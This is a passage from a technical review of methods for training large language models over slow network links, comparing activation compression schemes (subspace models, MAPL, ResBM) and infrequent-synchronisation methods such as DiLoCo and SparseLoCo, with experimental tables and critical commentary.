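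Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, also found that bottleneck layers slowed learning substantially. They attribute most of the slowdown to the interrupted residual connections and less to the shorter vector. In an ordinary model, an early layer's output can reach the last layer unchanged because later layers only add to it, and gradients can return by the same route. With a bottleneck at each of seven boundaries, activations and gradients must pass through 14 additional matrices.

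Pluralis first tried a cruder method that needs no additional matrices. It drops the same 90% of positions from every token's vector, as *Beyond Top-K* describes. Top-k sparsification instead chooses different positions for each token, which disturbs the set of directions that later layers rely on. Dropping the same positions doubled the training speed of an 800-million-parameter model on 80 Mb/s links without harming quality. Pluralis considered this speedup far too small, because internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than data-centre links.

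### Subspace models

Pluralis' next method restricts the layers so that they can only write in a few directions. A layer adds to the vector in two places, after its attention part and after its feed-forward part:

x_new = x + a·W_a + f·W_f,

where a and f are the intermediate results of the two parts, and W_a and W_f are the matrices that convert them to the width of x. Everything the layer adds is a combination of the rows of these matrices. If the rows lie in the same k-dimensional subspace in every layer, then so does the sum of all the additions.

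Let U be a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace, and let e be a fixed embedding that every pod can look up for itself. The two pods then compute

send: c = (x − e)U

restore: x = cUᵀ + e.

Suppose vectors have three numbers and the subspace has one direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A token's fixed embedding is (1, 0, 2) and the layers have added 5u, so the vector is now (4, 4, 2). The sender subtracts the embedding, which leaves (3, 4, 0), takes the dot product with u, and sends the result, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The receiver computes 5u + (1, 0, 2) and recovers (4, 4, 2) exactly. In an ordinary model, whose layers can add vectors outside the subspace, the vector might have been (4, 4, 3). The sender would still have sent 5, and the receiver would have got the last number wrong.

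The embeddings vary too much to fit into a small subspace, and forcing them into one harmed the model. *Subspace Networks* therefore gives each token a fixed embedding that can point in any direction and a trainable one inside the subspace.

The backward pass sends gU, where g is the activation gradient, and so discards the part of g outside the subspace. That part could only push the outputs of earlier layers in directions they cannot produce, so the remaining gradient is exact for the restricted model.

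Two changes to training keep the weights in the subspace. AdamW's separate step sizes would push the rows of W_f out of it, so the modified version uses one scale for each row. W_a must also be projected back into the subspace after every update. Every 500 updates, the software turns the subspace slightly towards the gradients falling outside it and sends the new U to all stages. Without these turns, the loss was higher, and the difference still seemed to be growing at the end of the test.

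#### What "lossless" means here

The compression is lossless in that the receiver recovers exactly what the sender had, but restricting the weights changes the model. W_f has d columns, but its rows can vary in only k directions. With k = 40 and d = 4,096, the values in the paper's main tests, this removes about 99% of the matrix's degrees of freedom. In Aboudib and colleagues' eight-stage setup, the subspace version of a 2-billion-parameter model has 1.26 billion trainable parameters, compared with 1.90 billion in the ordinary version. Part of that difference comes from the subspace version's frozen token embeddings.

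*Subspace Networks* proves that training under this restriction converges at the usual rate to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The proof does not show that this point is as good as the one an unrestricted model would reach, which only experiments can show.

#### The experiments by Pluralis

| Model | Training | Links | Perplexity | Speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, compressed | 12 hours | 80 Mb/s | 23.01 | 592 |
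| 2 billion, uncompressed | 12 hours | 100 Gb/s | 23.08 | 603 |
| 640 million, compressed | 12 billion tokens | Slow | 12.53 | 22,000 |
| 640 million, uncompressed | 12 billion tokens | Fast | 12.61 | 22,500 |

The perplexities are for WikiText in the first two rows and for C4, a large collection of web text, in the others. Both compressed models recover about 98% of the uncompressed speed and do slightly better on quality. The 2-billion-parameter test is weak evidence about quality, because 12 hours at the reported speed cover only about 26 million tokens. The smaller model's run is stronger evidence because it used almost 20 tokens per parameter.

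The largest test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 L4 GPUs in eight groups. Pluralis' researchers put each of the 32 layers in its own pipeline stage and ran two copies of the pipeline in parallel. They spread the groups over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with consecutive stages always in different regions. The links ran at 60 to 350 Mb/s. With compression, training matched the loss curve and speed of the same GPUs in a single region with links of at least 16 Gb/s. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

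This is good evidence about speed, although an L4 is much slower than an H100 and so needs less bandwidth. It is weaker evidence about quality, because runs whose training curves match early can differ later.

### MAPL: a learned projection at each boundary

Janson and colleagues remove the restriction on the weights. Their method, Manifold Aware Projection Learning (MAPL), gives every boundary its own d × k matrix A, called a projector, and trains it with the model. The sender subtracts an embedding and projects the rest, and the receiver reverses the projection and adds an embedding of its own:

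send: z = (x − e_p)A

restore: x̂ = zAᵀ + e_(p+1).

Here e_p and e_(p+1) are the token's embeddings at the sending and receiving stages. Activation gradients pass through the same projector. Compression discards any part of x − e_p outside the span of A's directions, but the model can learn to put useful information where A will preserve it.

The columns of A have to stay perpendicular and of length 1. Otherwise Aᵀ no longer reverses A properly, and each crossing stretches some directions and shrinks others. An ordinary optimiser step would break this condition, so MAPL updates A as follows:

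1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to A.
2. Remove the part that would stop the columns being perpendicular or change their length. For a gradient G, this leaves G − A·sym(AᵀG), where sym(M) is the average of M and its transpose.
3. Average the result with those from earlier steps.
4. Rescale it so that the step is about equally large in every direction, much as Muon does.
5. Take the step, and replace the result with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1.

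The sender then has to transmit the new A. In the running example at 16-fold compression, A would have 16,384 × 1,024 entries, so each update would send 34 MB across each boundary. That adds about 12% to the forward traffic if a batch has 16 microbatches and 0.1% if it has 2,048.

#### How much quality it preserves

Janson and colleagues trained all their models on 20 tokens per parameter, using Muon for most of the weights and batches of 512 sequences. For a 150-million-parameter model split into four stages, MAPL's loss was within about 0.08 nats per token of the uncompressed model's at 16-fold compression, the strongest they tried with projection alone. The table gives the losses for larger models with less compression.

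| Parameters | Compression ratio | Stages | Uncompressed | MAPL | Subspace model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4 | 4 | 3.13 | 3.156 | 3.39 |
| 150 million | 4 | 8 | 3.13 | 3.165 | 3.40 |
| 500 million | 6 | 4 | 2.84 | 2.79 | 3.09 |
| 500 million | 6 | 8 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 3.12 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 4 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 8 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 3.08 |

One compressed model did better than the uncompressed one by 0.05, as large as MAPL's gap at 1 billion parameters, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than the one in the table. On four multiple-choice tests, the 1-billion-parameter MAPL model with four stages averaged 43.3%, compared with 44.1% for the uncompressed model and 37.6% for the subspace model.

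Learning the projector contributes little to MAPL's advantage over the subspace model. With a fixed random projector, the 150-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.167, only 0.011 worse than with a learned one. Training the projector without keeping its columns perpendicular raised the loss to 3.210. Most of the advantage probably comes from leaving the weights unrestricted.

The embeddings at each boundary matter more. With eight stages, the loss was 3.209 without them and 3.165 with them. To save memory, MAPL stores k trainable numbers for each token and expands them to full width with a fixed random matrix. Janson and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 and k = 256, each table has 8.2 million parameters, and seven tables add 57 million to a 150-million-parameter model. The tables make up a much smaller share of a large model, but in small models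 the added parameters may offset some of the damage from compression.

#### Adding quantization

Janson and colleagues also combined MAPL with vector quantization, which replaces groups of numbers with the closest entries in a learned codebook. This doubled the compression ratio to 16 at 1 billion parameters, with losses of 2.76 and 2.74.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, the four-stage version averaged only 32.4%, compared with about 31% for random guessing. A loss gap of 0.08 cannot explain the low score, because the subspace model scored five points higher with a gap of 0.37. The quantized model may behave differently on short test questions than on the long texts used to measure its loss. The low score does not support multiplying the savings from narrowing and quantization.

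### ResBM: keeping part of the residual path open

Macrocosmos returned to bottleneck layers but kept a narrow residual path through them. Quinque and colleagues describe an early version built for the company's network for training over the internet. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model with three bottlenecks on up to 400 million tokens. They reported 128-fold compression with no significant loss in convergence.

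The 128-fold compression ratio is measured against 32-bit numbers. Shrinking each vector from 2,048 numbers to 32 gave a factor of 64, and sending 16-bit numbers gave the other factor of two, so the ratio is 64 compared with ordinary 16-bit training. The run was also very short, at about a quarter of a token per parameter, and Quinque and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The Residual Bottleneck Model (ResBM) by Aboudib and colleagues develops this idea. A boundary lies between the feed-forward part of one layer and the attention part of the next. Let p be the vector just before that feed-forward part. The two pods compute

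send: b = first k numbers of p + Enc(FF(p))

restore: p′ = (b, followed by d − k zeros) + Att(Dec(b)).

FF and Att are the ordinary feed-forward and attention parts. The encoder Enc narrows the vector from d numbers to d/4 and then to k, with a nonlinear function in between, and the decoder Dec reverses this. Only b crosses the link.

With four numbers per vector and k = 2, the residual part of (5, 1, 3, 2) crosses the boundary as (5, 1) and becomes (5, 1, 0, 0) on the other side. The first k positions therefore have an unbroken path through the whole model, on which layers only add. The other positions restart from zero after every boundary, and their earlier contents can cross only through the encoder.

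ResBM works with standard optimisers and places no restriction on the weights. Each boundary adds about d²/2 parameters. In total, these come to 3.1% of a 2-billion-parameter model with eight stages, but would be 0.1% for Llama across four pods.

In Aboudib and colleagues' tests of the 2-billion-parameter model, ResBM with 128-fold compression processed 21,600 tokens per second at 80 Mb/s. That was about as fast as the uncompressed model at 10 Gb/s and 98 times as fast as the uncompressed model at 80 Mb/s. But even 10 Gb/s links slowed the uncompressed model, and ResBM reached 36,800 tokens per second on them. ResBM kept about 59% of that speed at 80 Mb/s and about 90% at 400 Mb/s.

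#### A comparison between two optimisers

The first version of *ResBM* reports no loss of quality even at 128-fold compression. After 26 billion tokens of C4, the results for the 2-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Optimiser | Compression ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | AdamW | 1 | 21.75 |
| ResBM | Muon | 100 | 21.60 |
| ResBM | Muon | 128 | 21.77 |

The compressed models used a better optimiser than the uncompressed one. Aboudib and colleagues found that an uncompressed model learns faster with Muon than with AdamW. They kept AdamW for the baseline because it allowed comparison with earlier work and because models trained with Muon spread their activations over more directions, which makes the activations harder to compress.

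The table shows that a developer with slow links can match an AdamW model by switching to Muon. A developer with fast links could also use Muon, so the quality lost to the bandwidth cap is the gap between the compressed and uncompressed Muon models.

### Tests with the same optimiser

The November 2026 revision of *ResBM* compares compressed and uncompressed models, all trained with AdamW. At 2 billion and 3.5 billion parameters, ResBM's loss gap from the uncompressed models was about 0.24 to 0.30 nats per token at hundredfold compression. The subspace models' gap grew during training and reached 0.40 to 0.45.

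| Model | Stages | Tokens | ResBM gap | Subspace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, with 2,048-token texts | 8 | 5 billion | 0.25 | 0.43, growing |
| 3.5 billion | 16 | 9 billion | 0.30 | 0.45, growing |
| 8.6 billion | 7 | 11 billion | 0.15 | 0.19 |

These gaps are large compared with the 0.002 nats that four-bit communication added to the loss in the test by Liu and colleagues, or the 0.005 nats that one update of staleness added in the largest run by Zmushko and colleagues. Hundredfold narrowing saves far more bandwidth than either method could, but so far it has measurably reduced quality.

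#### Can both sides be right?

The subspace models' results here conflict with the 640-million-parameter run by Pluralis, which had no gap, but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. On C4, the uncompressed 640-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.6 after 12 billion tokens, while Aboudib and colleagues' much larger uncompressed model reached only 21.75 after 26 billion. Differences in vocabulary and training settings can both change perplexity considerably, and a poorly tuned baseline makes compression look less harmful than it is.

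Janson and colleagues' results also count against the claim of lossless compression. With only four- to eightfold compression, their subspace models had 8% to 15% higher loss than the uncompressed models when both were trained with Muon. Subspace models trained with AdamW did even worse, but the paper compares them with the same Muon-trained baseline.

When Janson and colleagues switched off the projection in their trained subspace models, the loss rose by 3.4 to 8.3 nats, in several cases to worse than random guessing. They conclude that the projection is an essential part of what the model learns. But if the weights had stayed exactly inside the subspace, removing the projection would have changed nothing. Their implementation may not have enforced the restriction as Pluralis intended, which would make it a poor test of the method.

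This objection applies less to the revised *ResBM* experiments, because Aboudib and colleagues took their subspace implementation from Pluralis' own published code, so I find their result the more convincing of the two. However, in the 2-billion-parameter runs, the subspace model had about a third fewer trainable parameters than ResBM, which accounts for some of its larger gap.

#### Pluralis' position

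Pluralis does not appear to have replied directly to either set of tests, though as of early December 2026 the later set had been public for only a few days. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on the same approach to collaborative training, still describes the compression of activations and gradients as lossless.

The closest thing to a reply is *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a public training run by Pluralis. The run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter subspace model on 500 billion tokens, and the model ended within "a small margin" of a centralized reference run. This is about 58 tokens per parameter, far more than in any of the critical tests, so the method remains usable over a long run. The report's abstract does not specify whether the reference model had the same restricted weights. If it did, the comparison measures the effects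 of training over the internet but not the effect of restricting the weights.

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists subspace models as a foundation of the company's training system, which uses them for hundredfold compression. Macrocosmos is integrating ResBM into its own system. Janson and colleagues have no such product, but they were comparing their own method with a competing one.

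The experiments are also small, which matters for gaps of this size. The *ResBM* comparisons use one run per setting, so they don't show how much the loss varies by chance. In a set of 12-hour runs in the paper's first version, 128-fold compression gave a loss 0.05 lower than 100-fold compression with both optimisers, although the loss should have been slightly higher. The batches usually held about 33,000 tokens (32 sequences of 1,024), compared with Meta's 16 million. The runs in the table above stopped at about 1 to 3 tokens per parameter.

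### The 8-billion-parameter run and the effect of size

Aboudib and colleagues designed their largest comparison to match Pluralis' public model. They kept its width of 5,120, its seven stages and the number of bytes it sends per token, and trained each model on seven H100 GPUs. The subspace version has 32 layers, and the 26 before the last boundary have restricted weights. ResBM reaches nearly the same number of trainable parameters, 8.66 billion, with 21 layers, because its layers are unrestricted. The uncompressed baseline also has 21 layers.

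ResBM overtook the subspace model within the first billion tokens. After 11 billion, ResBM's gap was 0.15 and the subspace model's was 0.19. The subspace model's gap was no longer clearly growing, and Aboudib and colleagues say longer runs are needed to tell whether it grows. ResBM was also slightly faster, at about 8,400 tokens per second compared with 8,100.

Both gaps are much smaller than in the runs with 2 billion and 3.5 billion parameters. This may not mean that narrowing harms larger models less, because several other things changed too. The smaller models had a boundary after every layer except the last, while the 8-billion-parameter ResBM had six boundaries in 21 layers. Other experiments in the same paper show that ResBM's loss rises with the number of boundaries. The subspace model also had as many trainable parameters as ResBM this time. The data and batch size differed from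 those of the 3.5-billion-parameter run. The learning rate was still close to its peak when training ended, whereas developers normally lower it towards the end to reach a better final loss.

If the number of layers between boundaries explains most of the improvement, ResBM should do well in large pods. Llama split across four pods would have only three boundaries in 126 layers. Subspace models would benefit less from large pods, because their restriction applies to every layer before the last boundary, however few boundaries there are. With four pods, that would be 95 of the 126 layers.

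A wider model also sends more numbers at the same compression ratio. Hundredfold compression leaves 40 numbers per token at a width of 4,096 and 164 at Llama's width, and the larger number may preserve more of what later layers need. But a model that trains for longer may use more of its capacity, and so lose more when compression removes some of it. The growing gaps at 2 billion and 3.5 billion parameters are consistent with that.

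Pluralis has since trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens, but that run was a test of its software. No published experiment varies model size while keeping the optimiser, data, tokens per parameter and number of layers between boundaries the same, so it is unknown whether the loss gap shrinks as models grow.

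## Keeping several pipelines in step across capped links

Even without a cap, the example pipeline of four pods would need about six years to process the 16 trillion tokens of Llama's training run. Meta finished in about two months because it had 16,384 GPUs, enough for 32 such pipelines.

Adding stages to a single pipeline soon stops helping, because each stage raises the data rate that every link must carry and Llama has only 126 layers to divide among them. With one layer per pod, each link would need about 700 Gb/s instead of 22 Gb/s. Adding a second pipeline leaves the load on the existing links unchanged, but the two pipelines have to synchronize their weights, and that traffic also crosses capped links.

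A pod only has to synchronise with the pods that hold the same layers in the other pipelines. Each of the example pods holds 101 billion parameters, so one exchange of weight gradients at 16 bits transfers at least 202 GB in each direction. If 32 pipelines share Meta's batch of 16 million tokens, each pipeline computes for 6.2 seconds per update. Synchronising at every update would therefore require 260 Gb/s per pod, 12 times what a pipeline link needs.

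### Inner and outer steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced this traffic by letting replicas train alone for long periods. One round works as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same weights θ and takes H local steps on its own data, normally with AdamW. These are the inner steps.
2. Replica m calculates how far its weights have moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m. This difference is its outer gradient.
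3. The replicas average their outer gradients to get Δ.
4. Every replica applies the same outer step, which uses momentum v:

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94, an average decrease of 0.08. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the first outer step is 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.072) = 0.061, so both replicas continue from 0.939. If the average decrease in the next round is also 0.08, momentum increases the step to 0.087.

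With several pipelines, each group of twins can do this for its own layers. AdamW training already stores three numbers per parameter, and the outer weights and momentum add two more.

Douillard and colleagues tested a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 500 local steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. Both runs continued from a partly trained model, though starting DiLoCo from random weights made little difference. Increasing the number of local steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

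With 100 local steps, the example pods would average 2.6 Gb/s instead of 260. However, DiLoCo sends everything at once, and the replicas wait until the transfer finishes. At 22 Gb/s, each exchange would take at least 73 seconds after about ten minutes of computing.

### Sending a few layers at a time

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of that wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into three-layer fragments and synchronised them at different times. Each fragment still takes H local steps between exchanges, but the traffic no longer comes in one large burst. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each replica mixes it with its own current weights.

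The method sends outer gradients as 4-bit floating-point numbers, and each replica sums them at 32 bits. Sending them at 4 bits did no visible harm in the tests.

The longest comparison used a 1-billion-parameter model, two replicas, 100 local steps and 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both ended at a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Douillard and colleagues estimate that the run would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth, and that at 1 Gb/s it would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism.

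Two replicas are an easy case for overlapping. *LACCO* (2026) compares several overlapped versions of DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model, keeping the total batch size fixed. With 16 replicas, ordinary DiLoCo had a loss of 3.143. A version in which each replica uses its own outer gradient until the average arrives had a loss of 3.445, because one replica's gradient is a poor substitute for the average of 16. The paper's own method, which applies only shared updates, had a loss of 3.154.

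### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo sends only the largest few percent of the values in an outer gradient, at 2 bits each. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) first added top-k sparsification to DiLoCo, and the loss rose sharply at high compression. They suspect the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large values it receives, so those values dominate later updates.

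SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback, with each replica's unsent values in a store e:

e ← βe + Δ_m

send s = Q(top-k(e))

e ← e − s.

Q is the quantization. The replicas average what they receive and subtract it from the shared weights.

Suppose an outer gradient is (0.50, 0.20, −0.10) and the replica may send one value. It sends 0.50 and keeps the other two in its store. If the next outer gradient is (0.10, 0.20, −0.10) and β is 0.95, the store becomes (0.10, 0.39, −0.195). The replica then sends the second value, so small changes that persist still get sent, but later.

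The store also provides much of the benefit of momentum. In a test with a 512-million-parameter model, removing DiLoCo's outer momentum raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Replacing it with a separate momentum on each replica, and deleting the largest quarter of the momentum values after every round, gave a loss of 2.761.

The main comparison used the same model with eight replicas, 15 local steps for the two DiLoCo-type methods, and 10 billion tokens.

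| Method | Values sent | Size of each message | Synchronisations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallel | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo sent almost 900 times less data than ordinary training, with a loss gap of 0.01. Using one bit per value failed completely, with a loss of 4.79. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and 50 local steps, the gap was 0.02.

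### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs and a full copy of the model. They synchronised after 30 local steps, or 11.8 million tokens per participant.

Each participant sent the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096. Each value sent took 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position, which comes to 0.22 bits per parameter over the whole block. Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146 relative to 32-bit numbers, which is equivalent to 73 relative to 16-bit numbers.

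Each round reportedly took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. The stated limits per node were 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. These figures are inconsistent if a node is a whole participant. One compressed message is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the messages of 19 others would take ten minutes. The GPUs would then spend only 60% to 70% of the time computing. The figures would roughly fit if each of a participant's eight GPUs had its own upload and download limits. I would therefore treat 94.5% as a result for connections of a few gigabits per second.

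The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% and Llama scored 84.3%. The two models had different training data, so these scores can't be used to calculate a loss gap.

### Sparse messages add up at the receiver

Covenant's downloads were large because each participant chose its own positions to send. If receivers collect every message separately, incoming traffic grows with the number of replicas. Sarfi and colleagues note that summing values at shared positions in transit would reduce this traffic.

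The table shows each method applied to the example's 32 pipelines at full speed. The first three rows give the minimum, and a ring all-reduce would nearly double it.

| Method | Sent per pod | Received per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients at every update | 260 Gb/s | 260 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, 100 local steps | 2.6 Gb/s | 2.6 Gb/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 100 local steps, 4 bits | 0.65 Gb/s | 0.65 Gb/s |
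| SparseLoCo with Covenant's settings | 0.12 Gb/s | 3.7 Gb/s |

SparseLoCo is clearly the best of these under a link cap, because each pair of twins needs only 0.12 Gb/s. Streaming DiLoCo does better under an uplink cap, where SparseLoCo's 3.7 Gb/s of incoming traffic counts in full. Under either cap, the pipeline's uncompressed activations are again the larger problem, at 22 Gb/s per link.

### Replicas that do not wait for one another

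All the methods so far keep the replicas on a common timetable, so one slow or broken pod can hold up the rest. This is a particular risk with sealed pods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) lets each replica run at its own pace. The replicas send fragments to a central synchroniser, which can proceed once a minimum number of replicas, as few as one, have sent theirs. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens since their last exchange.

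The short wait mattered in a test with chips of different speeds. Waiting for all eight replicas kept the chips busy 84% of the time. Going ahead with whichever replica came first raised this to 100% but lowered the average score on text benchmarks from 54.4 to 51.4. With the short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 55.3.

The team also simulated frequent hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Eight decoupled replicas did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could drop and re-add groups of chips. Benchmark scores matched those from data parallelism for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

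The design saves less bandwidth than the methods above. It sends one of 24 fragments at every step, which would average 11 Gb/s per example pod at 16 bits. Its main advantage is that a delay in one pod does not stop the others.

### How loss changes with the number of replicas

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much DiLoCo reduces model quality across a wide range of model sizes. They used 30 local steps and 20 tokens per parameter, and tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each combination up to 2.4 billion parameters. The table shows some of the losses.

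| Parameters | Data parallel | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | n/a |

For N parameters and R replicas, their joint fit is

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × R^(0.0116),

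so each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. The real penalty shrinks as models grow, which this formula cannot express. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas. By those curves, four replicas should overtake data parallelism at roughly 4 billion parameters and eight at roughly 10 billion. But four replicas were still 0.18% worse than data parallelism at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% worse at 10 billion, although the researchers did not tune those runs individually.

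DiLoCo with a single replica saves no bandwidth, but it beat data parallelism at every size in the table. Its outer momentum, like Muon, would also help a developer with fast links, so single-replica DiLoCo is a fairer baseline than data parallelism for measuring how much a bandwidth cap hurts training. The loss gap from that baseline was 0.034 with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.010 with four replicas at 10 billion.

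Beyond eight replicas, the evidence comes from smaller models and is less favourable. With 512 million parameters and 50 local steps, Sarfi and colleagues found the following losses, choosing the best share of values to send in each case:

| Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

AdamW with synchronisation at every step reached 2.69, so 32 replicas cost 0.19 even with the better method.

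With more replicas, each gets a smaller share of the batch. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the loss of quality to the inner optimisers, which have to estimate their step sizes from these smaller shares. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives a similar effect for a simpler optimiser, where several replicas produce noisier updates than one at the same total batch size.

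Enlarging the total batch helps only up to a point. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes the critical batch size, beyond which doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by much less than half. DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, but the best batch grows by only 27% when the number of replicas doubles, according to fits by Charles and colleagues.

### When a pipeline sends more than separate replicas

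If the whole model fits in one pod, a developer can give each pod its own replica and avoid stage boundaries between pods. Whether this sends less data between pods than a pipeline that spans them depends on how long the replicas train between synchronizations.

Suppose P pods form one pipeline that processes T tokens per second. Each link carries d numbers per token in each direction, or d × T numbers per second. As separate replicas, the same pods process T/P tokens per second each. If a replica processes K tokens between synchronisations, it sends its N parameters once every K × P/T seconds. At equal precision, the replica therefore sends less than a pipeline link if

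N × T / (K × P) < d × T, or K > N / (d × P).

For Llama and four pods, the threshold is 405 billion / (16,384 × 4), or about 6.2 million tokens. That is 47 of Meta's steps at 131,072 tokens per replica, or five minutes of computing. DiLoCo routinely uses more than 47 local steps.

The threshold halves under an uplink cap, because a middle pod in a pipeline has two boundaries to serve. A ring all-reduce doubles it. Compression moves it much further:

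K > (N / (d × P)) × (compression ratio of activations / compression ratio of weight gradients).

With activations at 4.41 bits and outgoing weight gradients compressed 73-fold, as in Covenant, separate replicas send less data than pipelines after only 300,000 tokens, which is fewer than three steps. Compressing the activations 100-fold instead would raise that threshold to 8.5 million tokens, still below Covenant's 11.8 million.

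Llama and its optimiser data fit in a pod of 128 H100s, with 3.7 TB left over. DiLoCo's outer weights and momentum add 3.2 TB at 32 bits, but these can stay in ordinary server memory between exchanges. A developer with such pods should therefore train Llama without pipelining across pods.

Pipelining across pods matters mainly when the model does not fit in one pod. A pod of 128 H100s can hold a model of roughly 640 billion parameters. A pod of 16 H100s could hold at most 80 billion, so Llama would need at least six of them. Unlike a limit on bandwidth alone, a limit on pod size therefore forces large models to be pipelined across pods, which takes more bandwidth.

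Pipelines also reduce the number of replicas. With 128 pods, a developer could run 128 replicas or 32, each a four-pod pipeline. At 512 million parameters, going from 8 to 32 replicas raised SparseLoCo's loss by 0.10, and going to 128 would probably raise it again. If the links can carry the activations, the pipelines may give the better model.

### Compressed pipelines with rare synchronisation

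Several groups have combined the two approaches. In Pluralis' public training run, Avraham and colleagues used seven compressed pipeline stages, with many participants holding copies of each. The copies of a stage took local training steps and, in the background, averaged a small fraction of their weights with each other at a time. In smaller tests on models with 1 billion parameters, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of participants joined the averaging.

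*AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) made both the pipeline stages and the averaging asynchronous, and matched fully synchronous training on models of up to 1 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) combines Streaming DiLoCo with a compressor that replaces each gradient matrix with a product of two much smaller ones. DiLoCoX used pipelines that rarely synchronise to train a model of 107 billion parameters.

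Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing whether the losses add up. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, they trained a 512-million-parameter model in four stages, with eight replicas, and compressed the activations at stage boundaries eightfold by projecting them into a fixed subspace.

| Training | Uncompressed boundaries | Compressed boundaries | Difference |
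|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, synchronised at every step | 2.75 | 2.81 | 0.06 |
| SparseLoCo, 50 local steps | 2.73 | 2.84 | 0.11 |
| SparseLoCo, retuned for compression | 2.73 | 2.82 | 0.09 |

The combination reached 2.82 at best, compared with the 2.79 expected if the effects added up, so compression did somewhat more damage when the replicas trained alone. Obeidi and colleagues argue that compression pushes the updates in the same wrong direction each time, and that this error builds up over local steps, whereas frequent synchronisation limits it.

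The AdamW baseline may also be too weak. It used a lower learning rate than SparseLoCo, and Sarfi and colleagues reached a loss of 2.69 with AdamW at the same model size and number of tokens. The combination's loss is at least 0.13 higher than that.

Stronger compression raised the loss further, to 2.96 at 96-fold, which is 0.23 above SparseLoCo alone. The gap did not shrink with model size. At eightfold compression it was 0.07 for 178 million parameters, 0.11 for 512 million and 0.16 for 1 billion, though the largest model trained with only two replicas and much smaller batches.

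Leaving half of the replicas uncompressed reduced the loss slightly, from 2.84 to 2.82. This option applies only when some pods can hold a whole replica and others cannot, so it is unavailable when all pods are the same size.

Training the fully compressed model on 12 billion tokens instead of 10 billion brought it to 2.78, which closed about half the gap. Obeidi and colleagues argue that the extra training is worthwhile because compression saves far more time on slow links than the extra tokens take. In their simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model in four stages, eightfold compression kept the chips computing more than 97% of the time on links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. That result depends on stages with little computing power. With 128 H100s per stage, the link-rate formula gives about 8 Gb/s for the same model and compression.

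## Training runs measured on slow or restricted links

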